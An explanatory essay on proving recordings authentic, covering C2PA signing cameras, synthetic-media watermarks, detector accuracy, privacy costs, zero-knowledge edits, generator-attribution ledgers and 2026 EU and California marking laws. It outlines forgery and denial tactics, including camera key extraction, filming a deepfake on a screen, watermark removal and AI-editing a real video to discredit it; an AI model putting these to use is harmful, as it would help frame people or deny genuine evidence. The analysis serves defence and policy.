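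## Proving that a recording is real, and what that costs in privacy

The prisoner's case would be simpler if the bystander's phone had cryptographically signed the video as she recorded it. The city's lawyers could still dispute what the video meant, but they would struggle to argue that software had generated it. A signature can therefore defeat a false denial, while a watermark that marks a file as synthetic supports the denial of someone framed with a forgery. Detection software is supposed to help in both cases, but it makes too many mistakes to settle a dispute by itself.

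### What a signing camera proves

The main standard for signed recordings comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology, camera and media companies. A camera that follows the standard holds a private key and a certificate that vouches for the key. When somebody takes a picture, the camera works in three steps:

1. It computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image.
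2. It writes statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the camera model, the time and perhaps the location, and hashes each of them.
3. It signs the hashes and stores the assertions, signature and certificate in the file as a "manifest".

Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the signature. If they match and the checker trusts the certificate, the file is exactly what the camera produced.

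Editing the picture changes its hash, so it no longer matches the one in the first manifest. An editing program that supports C2PA therefore adds a second manifest, which identifies the original, lists edits such as a crop, and carries the program's own signature. A viewer who doesn't have the original has to trust that the program listed the edits correctly.

Many files lose their manifests before anyone sees them. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that platform re-encoding, file conversion and screen capture can all strip a manifest. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes C2PA's remedy, in which an invisible watermark or image fingerprint lets a checker find a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere. This makes the proof last longer, but somebody has to keep a searchable collection of records about people's pictures.

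If the signature survived, it would refute a police commander's claim that AI generated the video of the beating. It would not refute a claim that actors had staged the scene, or that the prisoner had attacked first, before the recording began. Signing would also have done little to settle the dispute over the Thiagarajan tapes, because whoever recorded them never came forward with an original file.

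### How signing fails

Anyone who extracts a camera's secret key can sign anything with it. In 2010, the Russian company ElcomSoft extracted keys from Canon cameras that used an older authentication system, and made doctored pictures that Canon's own software accepted as original. Newer devices can keep their keys in protected chips, which makes the keys harder to extract.

A forger may be able to get a fake picture signed without having the camera's signing key. In September 2025, a photographer showed that a Nikon camera would accept an unsigned picture as one layer of a multiple exposure and then sign the result. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates, so honest photographers' authentic pictures also stopped passing the check.

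The simplest attack is to show a deepfake on a good screen and film it with a signing camera. The signature will be valid because the camera did record what was on the screen. Depth measurements, screen flicker or a signed location may reveal that a screen was filmed. A commander caught on a signed video could still claim that this had happened, but that denial is more specific than "it's AI", and an analyst can test it.

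### Watermarks on synthetic files

SynthID, a Google DeepMind system that OpenAI also uses, watermarks generated images with slight changes that people do not notice but software designed for it can detect. On September 30, 2026, an X account posted a video of a police officer freeing a bear cub from a highway barrier. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Verify tool found a SynthID watermark in a still from the video.

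A watermark in a file is strong evidence that somebody used the tool that adds it. Wu and colleagues cite a hoax photograph of a hospitalised American senator that Google's detector helped to debunk in July 2026. If the fake clip of Eric Eiswert, the school principal in Pikesville, had contained a recoverable watermark, he might have cleared his name in days instead of months.

Finding no watermark in a file does little to prove that it is real. Google's Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools, so someone checking a file has to try each company's software. People can also run generators such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 on their own computers, where no company can make them keep a watermark. Wu and colleagues describe MarkNull, an attack that removes watermarks from images.

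Suppose half of all fakes contain a detectable watermark and no authentic recordings do. Authentic recordings are then twice as likely as fakes to have no detectable watermark, so finding none would raise a viewer's belief that a recording is authentic from 53% to 69%. If any forger would have deliberately chosen a generator without watermarks, finding no watermark should not change her belief.

A watermark can even help someone discredit a real recording. The commander's friends could use an AI editor to make a trivial change to a frame of the authentic video, then circulate the copy, which would contain a watermark. Anyone who tested the copy would find that an AI tool had processed it and might wrongly conclude that the beating never happened. An earlier copy would expose the trick if somebody had kept one.

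### What detectors can add

Detectors look for statistical traces of synthesis, such as unnatural textures or faces that change shape slightly between frames, and need no help from the camera or the generator. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* describes detection across different generators as the field's central open challenge, since a detector trained on the traces of one generator may miss those of another. Compression also alters the traces, and most disputed recordings have been compressed several times.

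Tests on laboratory data make detectors look more accurate than they are. For the benchmark Deepfake-Eval-2024, Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected real and fake media that circulated online in 2024. The best commercial detectors classified about 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio correctly. Generators and detectors have changed since then, so these figures are only a rough guide to how detectors perform today.

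If a video detector is right 78% of the time for both real and fake videos, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. A viewer who was 53% sure that the beating happened should be 80% sure if the detector classifies the video as real, and 24% sure if the detector classifies it as fake. The verdict can help an investigator decide what to examine next, but it is far from proof.

A liar can also exploit detectors' false positives. If five detectors each wrongly flag about 22% of authentic videos, and their errors are independent, there is about a 71% chance that at least one will call a given authentic video fake. Detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower that chance. But a politician who wants to deny a real video needs only one favourable result to show supporters, and can leave out the others.

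### What signatures cost

A bystander who films the police may have good reasons to stay anonymous. A C2PA manifest does not have to include her name, but the phone's model, the time and the location would narrow a search for her. If her phone signs everything with the same key, an officer could also match the video to a signed holiday photograph on her Instagram. Google's Pixel 10 avoids this by signing each photograph with a new key.

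Signatures create a different problem for people who appear in private recordings. If the blackmailer's phone signs automatically, his intimate video of his former partner comes with proof that no software generated it, much as DKIM unintentionally authenticated stolen emails. Turning off signing on her own phone wouldn't help her, because he made the recording on his. He could remove the manifest, but a blackmailer would have no reason to.

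Signing also makes unsigned recordings less believable. In the earlier illustration, half of real beatings produced an authentic video, and one false allegation in 20 came with a fake. Suppose 80% of the authentic videos now reach viewers with a valid signature, and one false allegation in 1,000 comes with a signed fake, perhaps because somebody used a signing camera to film a fake playing on a screen.

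| Video | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any video, before cameras signed | 10 | 53% | 91% |
| Signed video | 400 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Unsigned video, when most authentic ones are signed | 2 | 18% | 67% |

The prisoner benefits greatly if the bystander's phone signs the video, but an unsigned video loses most of its value as evidence. The 18% figure applies only if viewers do not know why the signature is missing. If the bystander can show that she used an old phone that cannot sign, the ratio should return to about 10, although forgers would then have a reason to claim the same thing. People who cannot afford a new phone, or who must publish anonymously through an app that strips manifests, are in the worst position.

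For the woman in the intimate video, a signature has a smaller effect on belief. It raises her colleagues' confidence that the video is real from 91% to nearly 100%. She mainly loses the polite excuse that the video is probably fake. If her former partner's phone did not sign the video, the spread of signing would help her, because people would be more likely to suspect that an unsigned video was fake.

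### Proving less

Some designs let a witness prove that a recording is authentic while revealing less about herself. C2PA makes identity optional, so a bystander can leave out her name. The signature covers a hash of each assertion, such as the location, so she can also delete the location and the rest will still pass the check, with a note that she removed something. The camera should mix a random number into each hash, or an officer could recover the location by hashing likely addresses until one matched.

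Blurring a face is harder because it changes the image that the camera signed. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can solve this problem. Let x be the original image, s the camera's signature on its hash H(x), and pk the camera's public key. The witness publishes an edited image y and a description of the edit f, and proves that she knows an x and an s for which

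Verify(pk, H(x), s) = 1 and y = f(x)

If the edit f blurs one rectangle, viewers learn that the edited image y is a signed photograph with that rectangle blurred and nothing else changed. They never see the original, and they do not need to trust the editing program.

In 2024, Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh reported that their system, VerITAS, could produce such a proof for a 30-megapixel photograph in about 13 minutes for around 54 cents, and that checking it took less than a second. A minute of high-definition video contains roughly as many pixels as 120 of these photographs, so at the same rate a proof would take about 26 hours and cost about $65.

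A proof could also hide which camera took the picture, by showing only that the camera's key is on a list of trusted keys. The people who maintain the list would then need a way to exclude stolen keys without identifying honest users. The proof also cannot show that an edit was fair. If a witness crops a photograph of a prisoner, for example, viewers may know that it was only cropped, but not whether the missing part showed the prisoner holding a knife.

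These designs protect the person filming but could make things worse for the person filmed. The blackmailer could blur his own face, prove that the rest of the video is authentic and send it to his former partner's colleagues. She can plausibly deny the video only if outsiders have no way to verify it.

### Records of what a generator made

Companies that build generators can face false accusations too. *On Attribution of Deepfakes* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for telling which model produced a fake. The generators studied turn random numbers, called a seed, into a picture. For each suspected model, the method searches for the seed that comes closest to reproducing the fake, then picks the model with the closest match. It picked the right one of three face generators 97.62% of the time, though the work predates most of today's generators.

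That is useful for an investigation, but it cannot clear an innocent developer. Zhang and colleagues showed that a user can force some generators to produce any picture at all. A layer of the generator StyleGAN computes

output = A_γ × (x − μ)/σ + A_β

Here x is the layer's input, μ and σ are the input's mean and standard deviation, and A_γ and A_β are settings that normally come from the seed. If somebody sets the last layer's A_γ to zero and its A_β to a picture of their choice, the output is that picture. An accuser could use this to fake evidence that a developer's model had made an image.

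Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers record every image their models generate on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can secretly change. Each entry would contain the time, a hash of the model, the seed, a hash of the image and the developer's signature. Other computers would rerun the model with that seed and accept the entry only if they got the same image. If someone later blamed the developer for a deepfake, anyone could search the ledger for it. Zhang and colleagues call this plausible deniability, although the ledger would give the developer evidence that a denial is true.

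A dishonest developer could leave an image out, so the evidence would be weak unless developers had to record everything. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so a compressed copy of an image the developer made would match no entry. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning every generation takes a lot of computing power, and that a blockchain may have no reliable way to fetch the models from outside.

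The ledger would also harm users' privacy. Zhang and colleagues wanted the models to be publicly readable, so anyone could combine a model with the recorded seeds and recreate every picture on the ledger, including those users never published. A company could keep the records private instead, but outsiders would have to trust it, and police could demand to see what people had generated. Neither version covers models that people run at home without reporting what they make.

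### What the law requires

The European Union and California began requiring marks on synthetic media in August 2026. Of the two, only California has passed a law requiring cameras to mark authentic recordings.

| From | Where | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | EU | New generators mark their output, and deployers disclose deepfakes |
| August 2, 2026 | California | Large generators mark images, audio and video (all publicly accessible generators since September 30) |
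| December 2, 2026 | EU | Generators already on the market before August 2 mark their output |
| January 1, 2027 | California | Large platforms detect, display and preserve provenance data |
| January 1, 2028 | California | New models of cameras, phones and voice recorders mark recordings by default |

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of older systems four extra months, which ended on December 2. The European Commission's code of practice on how to comply is voluntary, but providers must still mark their output.

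Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that deployers, the people and organisations that use a generator, have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. The Act does not count someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes as a deployer. A man who makes a deepfake of his former partner out of spite therefore probably has no duty to label it under this article, though he may be breaking other laws.

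California amended its AI transparency rules on September 30, eight weeks after they took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amendment removed a threshold of one million monthly users and the requirement to offer users a visible label. The hidden mark in AI-generated content must, where technically feasible, convey the provider, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free tool that checks for their own marks, and the tool generally must not reveal personal information without consent.

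The amendment may make it harder to discredit an authentic video by running it through an AI editor. The mark must now show whether the system created the content or only altered it, so a viewer who found "altered" would at least know to look for an original. Minor changes such as cropping or resizing do not require a mark. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also announced a ban on deleting digital watermarks.

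The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) sets the rules for platforms and cameras. Platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to tell viewers whether a file has provenance data and, where feasible, must not knowingly strip that data or a digital signature. This should fix much of the problem of lost manifests. But the bill defines a digital signature as one that identifies "the user or entity" behind it, so a witness who signs in her own name should not expect a platform to remove her signature and would have to remove it herself before uploading.

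The default mark on a camera's recordings will give the manufacturer, device model and version, time and date, but not the owner. California's rule covers only devices first produced for sale there from 2028, so unsigned recordings from older phones will remain common for years. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) adds that only public authorities can sue over violations, for $5,000 per violation per day. Someone framed with an unmarked fake could not use this law to sue the company whose generator made it.

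A mark also has no effect on people who ignore it. Wu and colleagues report that Chinese authorities detained a man for publishing a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post had a label saying it was AI-generated.

### Signing only public duties

California's default will apply to a phone in a bedroom as well as one pointed at a police officer. A narrower rule would require signatures only from cameras that record public duties, such as those worn by police, installed in cells or used to film council meetings. Private phones would sign recordings only if their owners chose to. This rule would reflect the difference in what the commander and the woman owe other people.

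Signed official footage would settle whether a police department had altered what it released. It would have settled the claim of an Ontario defendant who said, without support, that police had manipulated body-camera footage. But signing would not make a department release anything, and in the Minab case the main obstacle was that the Pentagon withheld a report.

A camera can at least make missing footage visible. It would divide the recording into short segments and compute a linked hash for each one:

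h_n = H(segment_n, h_(n−1))

The camera would send each h_n to a court or an independent inspectorate as it recorded. If the department later deleted or replaced a segment, the remaining footage would no longer match those hashes. The inspectorate would not need to hold the footage, and the hashes would not reveal what the camera had filmed. An officer could still cover the lens or switch the camera off, but the record would show when it stopped, and a court could ask why.

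The narrower rule would do less for the bystander. If most private phones did not sign their recordings, the lack of a signature would be no reason to distrust her video, so its ratio would stay near 10 instead of falling to 2. But the department would have stronger proof, because its footage would have a ratio of 400. If it released an authentic clip that began after the beating, viewers might trust that clip over her video.

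Letting her choose whether to sign a recording would fix some of this, but the blackmailer could also choose to sign. A phone cannot distinguish misconduct from a private moment. She would also have to turn signing on before she knew she needed it, a problem Mike Hearn raised about messages.

A better compromise might borrow from message franking, in which only the platform can verify who sent a message. Every phone could attach a code to its recordings that only a court or an inspectorate could check. A bystander who filmed the police could then prove to the inspectorate that her video was authentic, but a blackmailer could not use the code to convince his former partner's colleagues that a recording was real. Newspapers could not check the code either, so the bystander would depend on an official body that might be too close to the police. A repressive government that controlled this body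 could also use the codes to authenticate a dissident's private recordings.

Police body cameras also film private people, including victims of violence in their own homes. If that footage leaked, a digital signature would make it impossible to deny that it was real. A department could blur the victims' faces and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had changed nothing else, but this would protect them only in footage it chose to release.

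The rule would also miss public business that officials conduct in private. A body camera records an officer's shift, but ministers can choose where they talk. If official phones and meeting rooms produced signed recordings, a minister who wanted to discuss a bribe would leave the phone at the office and meet in a restaurant.
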